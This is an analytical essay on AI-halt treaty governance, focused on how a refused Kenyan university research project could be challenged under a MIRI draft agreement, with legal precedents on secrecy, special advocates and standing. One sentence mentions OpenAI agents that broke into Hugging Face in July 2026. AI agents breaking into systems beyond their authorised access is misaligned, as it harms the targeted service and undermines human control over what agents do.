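The university could write to the technical body's Research Controls division. Under Article VIII, researchers can ask the division where the boundaries of restricted research lie, and the division can change them in response. This is the closest the draft comes to giving individuals a right of challenge. Every member state has a representative in the division, so a Kenyan official would take part. Writing to the division would not help much here, because it would only be answering whether work on the optimiser counts as restricted research. Even a favourable answer would not put the optimiser on the approved list or overrule the inspector, and the division has no deadline for giving one.

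The university could also ask the Director-General for an exemption. Article IV allows exemptions for safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and spotting crop diseases seems a reasonable candidate. But either Council member could veto the exemption, so the university would need the consent of the government that had just refused it.

The university could instead persuade the Kenyan government to complain under Article XI, which covers disputes and is open only to states. Kenya would notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. This process is fast and might produce an explanation, which Article IV does not require the inspector to give the university. If Kenya was not satisfied, it could ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter. But China is one of the Council's two members, and the Council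 would presumably need China's agreement to find against it. The Council might be able to act as the "neutral arbitrator" that MIRI suggests in a dispute between other states, such as Kenya and Brazil.

Even if China admitted a mistake, none of the listed remedies would give a university its permit. The Council may order extra monitoring, make the offending state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The list is open-ended, but everything on it is suited to a case where a government has secretly tried to build a superintelligence.

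The team would probably go back to an older optimiser or cut the run to below 10²² FLOP, where nobody needs permission or has to use approved techniques. Either way, no complaint would appear in the records.

The team would be unwise to start the run without permission. Under Article II, the coalition is to assume that any AI work that breaks the Article IV limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. This is a strange assumption to make about a crop model, but without it every secret project could claim to be about crops. The assumption also matters for Article XII, which lets a member state use force against activities aimed at superintelligence when it has credible evidence of them, because evidence of an unauthorised run then counts as evidence of the aim. Kenya could explain the facts through the dispute procedure, but the draft has no procedure for rebutting the assumption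 itself. Force must also be necessary and proportionate, so an attack on a crop laboratory is unlikely, but a poorly documented run at a military university in an unpopular country would be in more danger.

### Penalties and force

Researchers who break the rules would deal mainly with their own governments. Article IX would require each member to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punishes those who do banned work. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, and auditors from both countries may sit inside high-risk organisations. Member states must also not fund, teach, publish or host banned work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

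People who face punishment might be better protected than people who ask for permission. If Kenya fined the head of the Nairobi team, she could challenge the fine in a Kenyan court. The court would have to apply the technical body's definitions, but it would be independent of the two governments that run the agreement. It is not clear that any court would have power over the inspector who turned down her application.

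Article XII covers what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member can take such action on its own initiative, against members or non-members. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it can skip these steps in an emergency. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate.

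This article contains some of the draft's best provisions for challenge. A state that uses force must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at once or as soon as security allows. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. A government that bombed a data centre would therefore have to explain itself publicly, but an inspector would not have to give a university any reason for turning it down.

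The review would come after the bombing, however, and the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues kept the deadlines in the dispute procedure short so that states might wait for a ruling before attacking, but they concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Article X gives whistleblowers unusually strong protection, including asylum for them and their families. It is meant for people who reveal hidden chips or secret training runs, but it covers anyone who reports a violation of the agreement. Because the agreement forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site, an official who revealed that inspectors were copying a university's research for companies in their home countries could also claim protection. This may be the draft's most useful check on inspectors, though someone would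 still have to act on the report.

### What the two governments do with their own AI

The draft's limits on training apply to the United States and China as well as to everyone else, which in this respect makes it much better than a halt by one state that exempts itself. But military and intelligence data centres, many of which the two governments would presumably own, may get lighter treatment under Article VII, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see this as unfair.

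The draft also contains little about running existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much, and they wanted people to keep benefiting from them. Models have improved since then. Under the draft, people could keep using systems like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and inspectors would mainly check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training. If either government used such systems to spy on people or to influence elections abroad, a smaller country would struggle to find an article that the government had broken.

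The authors discuss whether their plan would help authoritarian governments. They accept that officials could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, and they suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their main reply is that having no halt would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. If they are right about superintelligence, this is a good reason to prefer their halt to no halt, but it doesn't explain why Kenya should have so little say in the halt.

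### When the halt ends

Under Article XV, the agreement has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions in their commentary, but the fifteen articles do not contain them. The conditions include a research field with a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project that the whole world can monitor.

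The decision would therefore require amending the agreement, which under Article XIV takes the consensus of the Executive Council. Other members may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. They may also attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot change anything there. The technical body tests new models under Article XIII to see whether the thresholds still make sense, but outsiders would normally see at most a summary of the results. Either the United States or China could keep the halt going indefinitely by declining to discuss it, which would leave no decision for anyone to challenge.

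The authors think it is good that the rules are hard to loosen, since politicians will come under pressure to relax them. This is a fair point, because a ban that ended whenever someone produced an exciting product would not be worth having. As a compromise, the Council could be required to give each review conference its reasons for continuing the halt, without the halt lapsing if the reasons were poor.

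Threatening to leave would not give ordinary members much leverage over the Council either. A member can withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. These conditions make sense, because otherwise a country could collect chips as a member and then leave to build a superintelligence. The United States and China could pressure the Council by threatening to leave, since the agreement would collapse without them.

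### Other ways to write the treaty

Some of these gaps are absent from an earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft would have created an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state had a vote at an annual conference. Its executive council would have had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. Most council decisions would have needed only a majority, and no country would have had a veto.

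The Nairobi team would have done better under that version. If the agency did not answer an application within thirty days, the application counted as approved. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked, but the Kenyan government could appeal against excessive delay to the agency's director or the executive council. The November version no longer has the deadline or the appeal. The agency would also have kept the team's plans confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the later technical body would share them with the US and Chinese governments.

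The newer text improves on the If Anyone Builds It draft in some respects. The older draft restricted research much more broadly and covered any AI methods beyond machine learning. It also proposed monitoring the whereabouts of some researchers, while the newer text mentions only their employment. Amending the older draft would have required the support of every member, or at least no objections, so a single small state could have kept the halt in place forever.

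Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it reflects who holds power over AI, and because an agreement with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. Neither superpower seems likely to accept a council that could outvote it on national security. If so, the version that governments are more likely to sign is also the one that gives most countries less power to object. A compromise might keep the two vetoes over loosening the thresholds, but let a panel that neither government controls review refusals of single projects. The two governments would lose little, since no permit in the middle band could authorise a run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

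*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older proposal, leaves far more to national governments. It also bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, but has each state regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ itself. The Nairobi team would apply to a Kenyan regulator, show that it was following safeguards such as audits and risk assessments, and have whatever appeal Kenyan law allowed. This is better for the team if Kenya has good courts, but a careless regulator in some other country would leave everyone else worse off.

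Miotti's ban is also wider because it covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as building them. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. Everyone who relied on one of those models would have a complaint, as would the companies that trained them. States would review the threshold at least once a year, and a future international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. States would try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which could include arbitration only if both sides wanted it. A state could leave on six months' notice without giving up its chips.

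Other proposals differ in how many people can object. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and favours oversight above a compute threshold, which is closer to licensing than to a halt. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. After that, somebody would have to make the case for extending it.

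The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would forbid AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. It suggests separate bodies for political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring and settling disputes, so the council would not judge its own conduct.

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes that an international organisation control computing resources, and that every participating nation also be able to monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere. Kenya would hold some of the power that the MIRI draft in practice reserves for powerful countries, and could use it against a superpower that cheated. But spreading the power to halt would protect researchers from governments much less than it would protect countries from one another, because the Nairobi team would have to avoid alarming dozens of governments, any of which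 might be able to stop its work.

### Where governments stand

The official measures of summer 2026 fell well short of a halt. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the Trump administration issued two executive actions that kept the federal approach voluntary, with an emphasis on security and AI adoption. The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, although its transparency rules took effect on August 2. China continued building its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United Nations continued work on its own forum. Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist when they published it in conference proceedings in July.

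MIRI replies that this is true of many policies until a crisis or a surge of public support changes it. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure lines of communication and warn each other of major training runs. After that they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and other countries join once there is an agreement. By the time a country like Kenya joined, the two governments would already have decided who could refuse requests from its universities and who would hear complaints about those refusals.

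## Reasons, published rules and secret evidence

The inspector who turned down the Nairobi university's training run did not have to explain the refusal. To challenge it properly, the team would need to know which rule the inspector applied, why the inspector thought the run broke it, and what evidence the inspector had.

If the rule is published only after the decision, the team had no chance to comply with it, and the inspector can shape it to fit the case. If the inspector cites a rule but gives no reason, the team can't tell whether the inspector misread its code or understood the code and disagreed. A reason is also hard to challenge without the evidence behind it. If the inspector says that the new optimiser halves the cost of training, for example, the team can't dispute that figure without seeing the test that produced it.

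Pettit's first condition for a challenge was that decisions rest on reasons, not bargains. Girard (2013) points out in *Instituer l'espace de la contestation* that after a bargain, outsiders can complain only that the bargaining was unfair. A council of two superpowers would be prone to bargaining. For example, China might accept a refusal in Brazil because the United States had accepted one in Kenya, and lawyers would write the official reasons afterwards. Such swaps would be harder if officials had to record a technical reason when they made each decision.

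### When the explanation is the dangerous part

A halting actor could also have an honest reason for secrecy. Suppose its tests showed that the Nairobi optimiser, combined with a well-known way of preparing data, would let someone train a very dangerous model on a few hundred chips. Publishing the results would reveal the combination. Or suppose inspectors found a hidden cluster because its cooling system showed up in a power company's records. If they explained this in open court, other smugglers would know to use their own generators. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying their agreement risks leaking sensitive information. Even an unexplained refusal can reveal something, because if the authorities approve most new optimisers and reject one, other researchers will examine that one closely.

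The American government faced this problem in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced the design together from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons factories, without access to classified documents. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret no matter who works it out, and no official has to classify it first. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government asked the magazine to remove the sensitive parts and sued when the editors refused.

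Judge Robert Warren banned publication in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously harm the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war that killed everyone, which would make that freedom worthless. An actor that has halted AI development could use the same argument against nearly any experiment.

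The magazine also struggled to answer the evidence because the government filed some of it in secret. Its lawyers obtained security clearances and read the secret filings, but could not discuss them with Morland or the editors, who had refused clearances that would have restricted what they could write.

The ban lasted six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was helping the defence, found a more detailed report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Officials said that someone had declassified it by mistake, and the judge kept the ban in place. In September a local newspaper printed a letter from an amateur enthusiast that described much the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was broadly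 right. No appeal court ruled on whether information can be born secret.

Judge Warren perhaps should have given more weight to the narrower question of how much harder it would be for a foreign weapons programme to learn all this without the magazine. The report at Los Alamos bears directly on that question. Someone reviewing a halt could likewise ask whether a forbidden method is already in textbooks or in use elsewhere. Challengers could argue this in public, because the evidence is already public.

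### Publishing the criteria

The simplest way to explain decisions without revealing secrets is to publish the criteria in advance. This works well for limits on computation. Scher and colleagues publicly argue for a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and a ceiling that is too high could be disastrous. A critic could reply that models above the ceiling have been in use for years, and both sides could argue the point without secret information.

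Published rules work less well for research. A list of approved optimisers would reveal almost nothing secret, because everyone already knows them, but the Nairobi team could not learn from it why theirs is missing. A list of forbidden optimisers would be more informative but much more dangerous, because it would show anyone who wanted to cheat which methods to try. An actor could avoid both problems with a broad description, such as "methods that make training substantially more efficient", but this is so vague that it would cover a large part of computer science. The "born secret" rule was published too, and Morland could not tell from it which of his ideas were illegal.

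Publishing the criteria also does not show that the actor applied them correctly. The team might agree that dangerous optimisers should stay off the list and still think that its own optimiser is harmless. To argue that, it needs some information about its own case.

### A summary of the case

The usual next step is to give the challenger the gist of the case but withhold the details. The best-known test of how much the gist must disclose comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009).

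After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain detained without charge foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture at home. They could appeal to a special commission whose judges saw all the evidence, but the detainees and their own lawyers saw only the "open" part. Eleven men took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. The court accepted that Britain faced a public emergency and had good reason to protect its sources. It also held that the government must disclose as much as it safely could, and that each man must still be able to challenge the allegations effectively.

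Under the test, a government can hold back most of its evidence if the allegation is specific enough to answer. The court gave the example of a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could offer an alibi without knowing who had informed on him. But the procedure is unfair if the disclosed case consists of general assertions and the judges rely "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material.

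The court applied this to nine of the men, because the other two had left Britain before the hearings began. Five lost on this point because the government had told them about meetings with named suspects on particular dates, or purchases of particular equipment. The other four won. Two of them knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, and had seen evidence about the money, but not the evidence that supposedly linked it to terrorism. The other two knew little more than that the government accused them of belonging to certain extremist groups.

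Telling the Nairobi team only that its optimiser is too dangerous would fail this test. Telling it that the optimiser reached the same accuracy as the best approved one with 40 per cent less computation would probably pass, because the team could repeat the comparison and dispute the number. But the team would also learn from such a gist that it had found something valuable.

Later in 2009 Britain's highest court applied the test to control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on terrorism suspects. The government then had to choose between disclosing more and dropping the orders. By February 2010 it had dropped two of the three orders in that case and was still defending the third, according to the parliamentary evidence in Worthington's *Control Orders*.

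Courts require less disclosure when nobody's liberty is at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court accepted secret evidence in a dispute about security vetting, after asking whether the secrecy was necessary and whether there were enough safeguards. Refusing a single permit is more like refusing a security clearance than like locking someone up, as a halting actor would argue, but a ban on a whole line of research could end careers and delay treatments that many people need. The amount of disclosure required should arguably depend on the decision's total effect, including its effect on people who never applied for a permit.

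### Lawyers who may read the file

When a summary would reveal too much, the court can let a trusted lawyer read the evidence instead. Britain has done this since 1997 with "special advocates", barristers with security clearance who represent the interests of a person shut out of part of a case but do not take instructions from that person. They first press the government to disclose more, then test the evidence that remains secret. The challenger learns only what the advocate persuades the judge to release.

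The main weakness is that in the British system an advocate who has read the secret material may not speak to the challenger again without the court's permission. Suppose the file records that the Nairobi cluster ran at full power on a night when it should have been idle. The team might know that a technician was testing a cooling pump, but the advocate can't ask them about that night. Nine of the thirteen special advocates then serving described this difficulty to a parliamentary committee's inquiry in 2004 and 2005. The restriction can be avoided, since a Canadian committee that reviewed deportations let its cleared lawyers stay in touch with the person facing deportation even after the lawyers had read the file.

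Challengers also have to trust the advocate. Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, a judgment of the English High Court, recalls that some early detainees refused to take part because the law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers who had ordered the detentions. Since then, detainees have nearly always chosen their own advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), the government told an official review that this practice "should be discouraged". It declined to publish that submission, though nobody had suggested that anything in it was sensitive.

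The 2026 judgment concerned a Guantanamo detainee who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. His special advocate, Rachel Toney, had worked on a similar case and kept its secret files. She used them to argue that the government should search for more documents in the new case, and in December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour on the scope of the search. A few weeks later, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*, government legal staff took sensitive material, including privileged documents, from her safe. Chamberlain writes that advocates must be independent of government and be seen to be independent.

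An advocate who handled many appeals against a halting actor would build up the same kind of knowledge. She might notice that the actor had refused a Kenyan university something it had approved for an American one the year before. No single applicant could see this, so spotting such inconsistencies would be one of the most useful things an advocate could do. It would also give the actor a motive to take back her files after each case.

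A halt would also make advocates harder to find. Barristers can cross-examine a spy about a meeting, but few could judge a claim about an optimiser. Scientists with security clearance could, but most would probably have worked for the halting actor or for the companies it had shut down. If the actor also decided who received clearance, it could keep out anyone it found troublesome. If the actor were an AI system, the advocate might read the entire file and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

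### Hearings behind closed doors

Special advocates usually work in closed hearings, where the judge can rely on evidence that the challenger never sees. The challenger learns the result and whatever the judge can safely put in a public judgment.

The British government had a serious argument for extending these hearings to ordinary civil claims in 2013. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets it out. Under the older rules, a court that accepted that evidence was too sensitive to disclose had to ignore it. The government might then have to pay to settle a false claim because it couldn't use its own defence, and a claimant with a good case might lose because the document that proved it was secret. Either way, nobody found out what the intelligence services had done. A closed hearing at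 least lets a judge see all the evidence.

Many special advocates disagree. In 2012 fifty of them called closed hearings "inherently unfair and contrary to the common law tradition", in a statement quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (2012). In their evidence to Ouseley they said that the procedure could never be fair, and could be defended only on the ground that the alternatives were sometimes worse. They also said that courts tended to accept the government's brief assurance that it had considered less drastic options, and that the government rarely had a reason to hurry and might take more than a year to disclose documents. The law requires judges to review whether a case still needs to be closed, but the advocates could not find one case in which this review had ended the secrecy.

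In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused to take new cases until the government fixed the system. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), by an advocate with over twenty years in the role, explains that they objected mainly to the lack of support, since the government had not acted on Ouseley's recommendations. Their pay scale had also not changed since 2001. These complaints deserve a lot of weight because, apart from the judges, advocates are the only people outside government who have seen closed hearings. But judges who regularly deal with these cases have expressed much more confidence in the system, and better funding could meet several of the complaints, though not the advocates' inability to talk to their clients.

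### Redaction and delay

The last method is to hold back the dangerous details for a time, or to show them only to people who need them. A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 shows how hard this is.

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person, and the teams wanted to learn which mutations might change that. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials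 were supposed to work out how to give those details to scientists and health agencies that had good reason to see them.

No workable system for this emerged. Export controls and freedom of information laws stood in the way, and somebody would have had to decide which researchers in which countries qualified. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting made up largely of flu specialists favoured publishing the papers in full. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted 18 to 0 in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Both papers were out by the end of June.

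Several things had changed the members' minds. The revised papers made the results clearer, and Fouchier explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members heard that knowing the mutations could help health workers spot dangerous strains in poultry. A new US policy for overseeing this kind of research was also ready. The members also received a classified briefing on the risk of misuse, so the public could not fully judge why the board had reversed itself. Michael Osterholm, a board member, later complained that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication.

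The board had the scientists' full manuscripts, and the scientists could answer its worries and revise their work, so the dispute went better than the *Progressive* case, where the judge had to either allow the article or ban it. But the board only gave advice. If a halting actor had held the power to decide, it might have kept the first answer and never held the second meeting.

Redaction also needs to fail only once to help a cheat, because nobody can take back a published method. This is a reason to delay publication, since the actor can always publish later. Under timed release, challengers would eventually see everything and could argue that the actor had misled people, even if it was too late to save their own project. In evidence to the Ouseley review, the University of York and the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law made a similar proposal, to ban the destruction of secret judgments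 and regularly check whether each could be made public.

But the government has a poor record with deadlines for scrutiny of its own secrecy. Parliament required the Ouseley review as soon as practicable after June 2018. Ministers appointed Ouseley in February 2021, published his report in November 2022 and, according to the Law Gazette, replied on May 29, 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. A halting actor would also have a better excuse, because AI secrets do not reliably become safer to publish with time. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a method that needed a national laboratory in one decade might be usable in a garage in the next. On the release date, somebody independent would therefore have to decide again whether to publish, and the actor would have to prove that the danger remained.

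### The least an actor could disclose

The European Court's test is a good starting point for a minimum standard, and a halt makes it easier to meet in one way. A government hides evidence from a terrorism suspect because he might use it. The Nairobi team already knows how its optimiser works, so the actor would reveal little by telling the team, in confidence, what the tests had found. The actor would need to withhold only information from elsewhere, such as an informant's name or the results of combining the optimiser with someone else's secret method. A reviewer should still see all the evidence, including what the actor withholds from the team.

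The actor would also have to publish information about its decisions, since editorial control belongs to the public as well as to the person who complains. A short entry for every decision could give the country, the type of project, the rule and the result. Outsiders could then check whether hospitals in the actor's own country got more exceptions than hospitals elsewhere, without learning anything about how to build a dangerous AI.

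It is harder to say what should happen when the actor refuses to disclose even this much. Letting it win every such challenge would lead it to plead secrecy whenever its case was weak, but if it always lost, a judge might have to approve a lethal training run because an official wouldn't name a source. One answer is to let the actor keep the run switched off while an independent reviewer examines the secret evidence, but never let it fine or imprison anyone on evidence they had no real chance to answer. The actor could also publish how often it relied on secret grounds. If nine in ten refusals rested on them, the published criteria would have little effect on its decisions.

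## Who may bring a challenge: states, researchers and public groups

Only governments can start a dispute under the MIRI draft, so the Nairobi team could be told in full why it was refused and still have no standing to contest the decision. The choice of who has standing largely determines which mistakes are reviewed. If only states can complain, the review body will hear mostly about things that bother governments.

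### Pettit's membership problem

In *Legitimate International Institutions*, Pettit asks who should control bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and calls this the membership problem. Control could belong to individuals everywhere, to all states, or only to states that properly represent their people, and he favors the last option.

Pettit's theory is about the freedom of individuals, but in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* he explains some of his reasons for focusing on states. Individuals can work together for long enough to change the world only if they form organised bodies, and states are the obvious candidates. He expects states to last, since a state that dissolved itself would only be letting another take its territory. Foreign power also reaches people through their states. If another government can dictate Kenya's laws, Kenyans don't control those laws, however fair their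 elections are.

*The Domination of States* (Gädeke, 2016) examines which states Pettit would not protect from outside control. A democracy qualifies for protection if its people really control it, and an undemocratic government may qualify if it is effective and does not oppress anyone. Governments that are oppressive or too weak to provide basic services do not qualify. Pettit thinks it "would be madness" to protect such a government as a matter of principle, because that could protect mass murder.

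The halt would also apply to the people who live under these governments. Pettit says every people has a claim against outside domination, whatever its government is like, but it is hard to see who would press that claim for a dictator's subjects.

Gädeke thinks Pettit should include every state. Even a people with a terrible government might one day set up a better one, and an outsider who controls the country controls that possibility too. A bad government may also protect its citizens in some ways, for example by keeping the currency stable against the wishes of powerful foreigners. Her best argument is that a powerful state that decides for itself which states to exclude already has the unchecked power that Pettit's theory condemns, even if its motives are good. A halting actor would be in this position, and it would be tempted to judge that the governments it quarrelled with were unrepresentative.

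Letting every state complain concedes little, because standing gives a dictator only the right to a hearing, and the review body can still reject the complaint. Pettit worried about shielding dictators from intervention, which is a much bigger concession. Gädeke notes that Pettit even sees some value in treating bad governments as if they were legitimate, since they may then feel pressure to respect at home the principles they sign abroad.

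Even if every government has standing, people still depend on their own government to bring a challenge. Thomas (2015), in *“Globalising Sovereignty”?*, finds that Pettit assumes a representative state acts with its members' authorisation, and hasn't said what should happen when such a state breaks international human rights standards. Kenya might easily qualify as representative and still ignore its university. Gädeke therefore wants individuals and groups to have stronger means of contesting international bodies directly. She also suggests attaching small citizen panels to those bodies to look for complaints among the wider public that officials have missed.

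Pettit has since become more open to participants other than governments. In *International Representation by State-independent Bodies*, he considers whether professional associations, trade unions or cities could represent their peoples in international organisations. He insists that a people can have only one final voice. If one set of delegates promised to relax border controls and another promised police cooperation that depended on strict ones, the state could not keep both promises. But a state can keep control without directing every move, by stepping in only when delegates stray. Under his proposal, a government that disliked what its country's delegates had agreed would first have to put its objections to them and hear their answer. An association of Kenyan universities could then argue in a halt's technical body without taking instructions from a ministry.

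Pettit's case for a single voice is about representation, and it depends on delegates committing their country to something, which a complaint does not do. If a Kenyan university calls an optimiser harmless and a Kenyan campaign group calls it deadly, a review body can weigh both arguments, and Kenya can carry out the ruling either way. His theory seems to allow a halt to have a few voting members while letting a great many people complain.

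### States that suffered no harm

People under an oppressive government sometimes get help from another country. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, are a recent example. In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacre, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Their own government was attacking them, and individuals cannot sue at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states.

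In November 2019 The Gambia, in West Africa, brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), no country without a direct connection to the alleged crimes had brought a case under the convention before. Myanmar argued that The Gambia had suffered no harm, and that if any country could complain, it was Bangladesh, which had taken in the Rohingya refugees. But Bangladesh had joined the convention on the condition that nobody could take a dispute to the court without the consent of every state involved, so if Myanmar was right, the case would probably never be heard.

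The court rejected this argument in July 2022. It reasoned that every party to the convention has an interest in seeing the others keep it (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026). Lawyers call duties that each party owes to all the others *erga omnes partes*. Most treaty duties are not like this. If one country charges an illegal tariff on another's rice, a third country that sells no rice generally has no dispute with either of them.

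The court used to be stricter about who could sue. In 1966 it dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule of what is now Namibia, including apartheid there, ruling that they had no legal interest of their own at stake. The judges split evenly, and the president cast the deciding vote. In 2012 the court allowed Belgium to sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad accused of torture, without asking whether Belgium had suffered any special injury.

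In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided on November 19, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for doing so. The judges ordered Myanmar to make reparations and help refugees return safely, and they accepted that The Gambia could seek these remedies for the victims. The judgment also has separate parts on the reports of UN investigators and on Myanmar's failure to cooperate. A distant state could therefore prove its case without its own inspectors. This matters for a halt in AI development because few countries could inspect a foreign data centre.

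The Rohingya were also lucky that The Gambia's justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked on prosecutions for the Rwandan genocide and had visited the refugee camps in Bangladesh. If another lawyer had held his job, there might have been no case. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 mostly Muslim countries, backed the case. In Pettit's terms, the Rohingya had influence, but it depended on someone else's goodwill.

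A treaty for a halt could copy the principle with one sentence stating that members owe the treaty's duties to one another collectively. Any member could then complain if a superpower secretly trained a forbidden model, or if a government used the ban on AI research as an excuse to jail its critics. In the second case, the critics' own country would be unlikely to complain.

### States outside the coalition

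Standing is useful only if some court or panel has power over the defendant. The Genocide Convention sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, while the MIRI draft sends them to an Executive Council run by the United States and China.

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and the other six did not consent to take part. In October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president cast the deciding vote.

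A country that refused to join a halting coalition would be in an even worse position. It could not complain that anyone had broken a treaty it never signed, even though the MIRI draft would let members use force against it. It could invoke the UN Charter's general ban on force, but neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A majority of the UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion without any superpower's consent, but the opinion would not be binding.

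A country outside the coalition could reasonably demand the "sovereign liberties" that Pettit thinks a free people should have, the national counterpart of a person's basic rights. These do not include contributing one-sidedly to global harms such as climate change. Dangerous training runs would presumably be excluded too, so an outsider would have a weak complaint if it objected only to being unable to build superintelligence. Its complaint would be stronger if the coalition had set the limits to suit its own companies. Pettit thinks an international order should work out these liberties through long debate, but an outsider has no part in that debate.

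He also offers a rough test of whether peoples dominate one another. Their representatives should be able to talk frankly, and nobody should have to speak like a supplicant or be entitled to speak like a master. If a diplomat has to flatter two governments to get a hospital cluster approved, the relationship fails the test even if they approve it.

Coalition members could fairly object to letting outsiders challenge everything, since a country could then refuse inspections and still take up the review body's time. One compromise would be to let outsiders challenge any force or sanctions aimed at them, on condition that they open the disputed site to inspectors. An outsider with an innocent data centre would have good reason to accept, so a refusal would be some evidence of a forbidden AI project. It should not count as proof, because the outsider might be protecting ordinary military secrets.

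### One project or the whole rule

The Nairobi team could challenge the refusal in two ways. It could accept the rule about new optimisers and argue that its own optimiser is harmless, which concerns only that team's code. Or it could argue that the rule covers too much, which concerns every laboratory in the field, including those that never applied because they expected a refusal.

American virologists had to make both kinds of argument between 2014 and 2017. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. That October the government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities. The pause covered work likely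 to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. Officials also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

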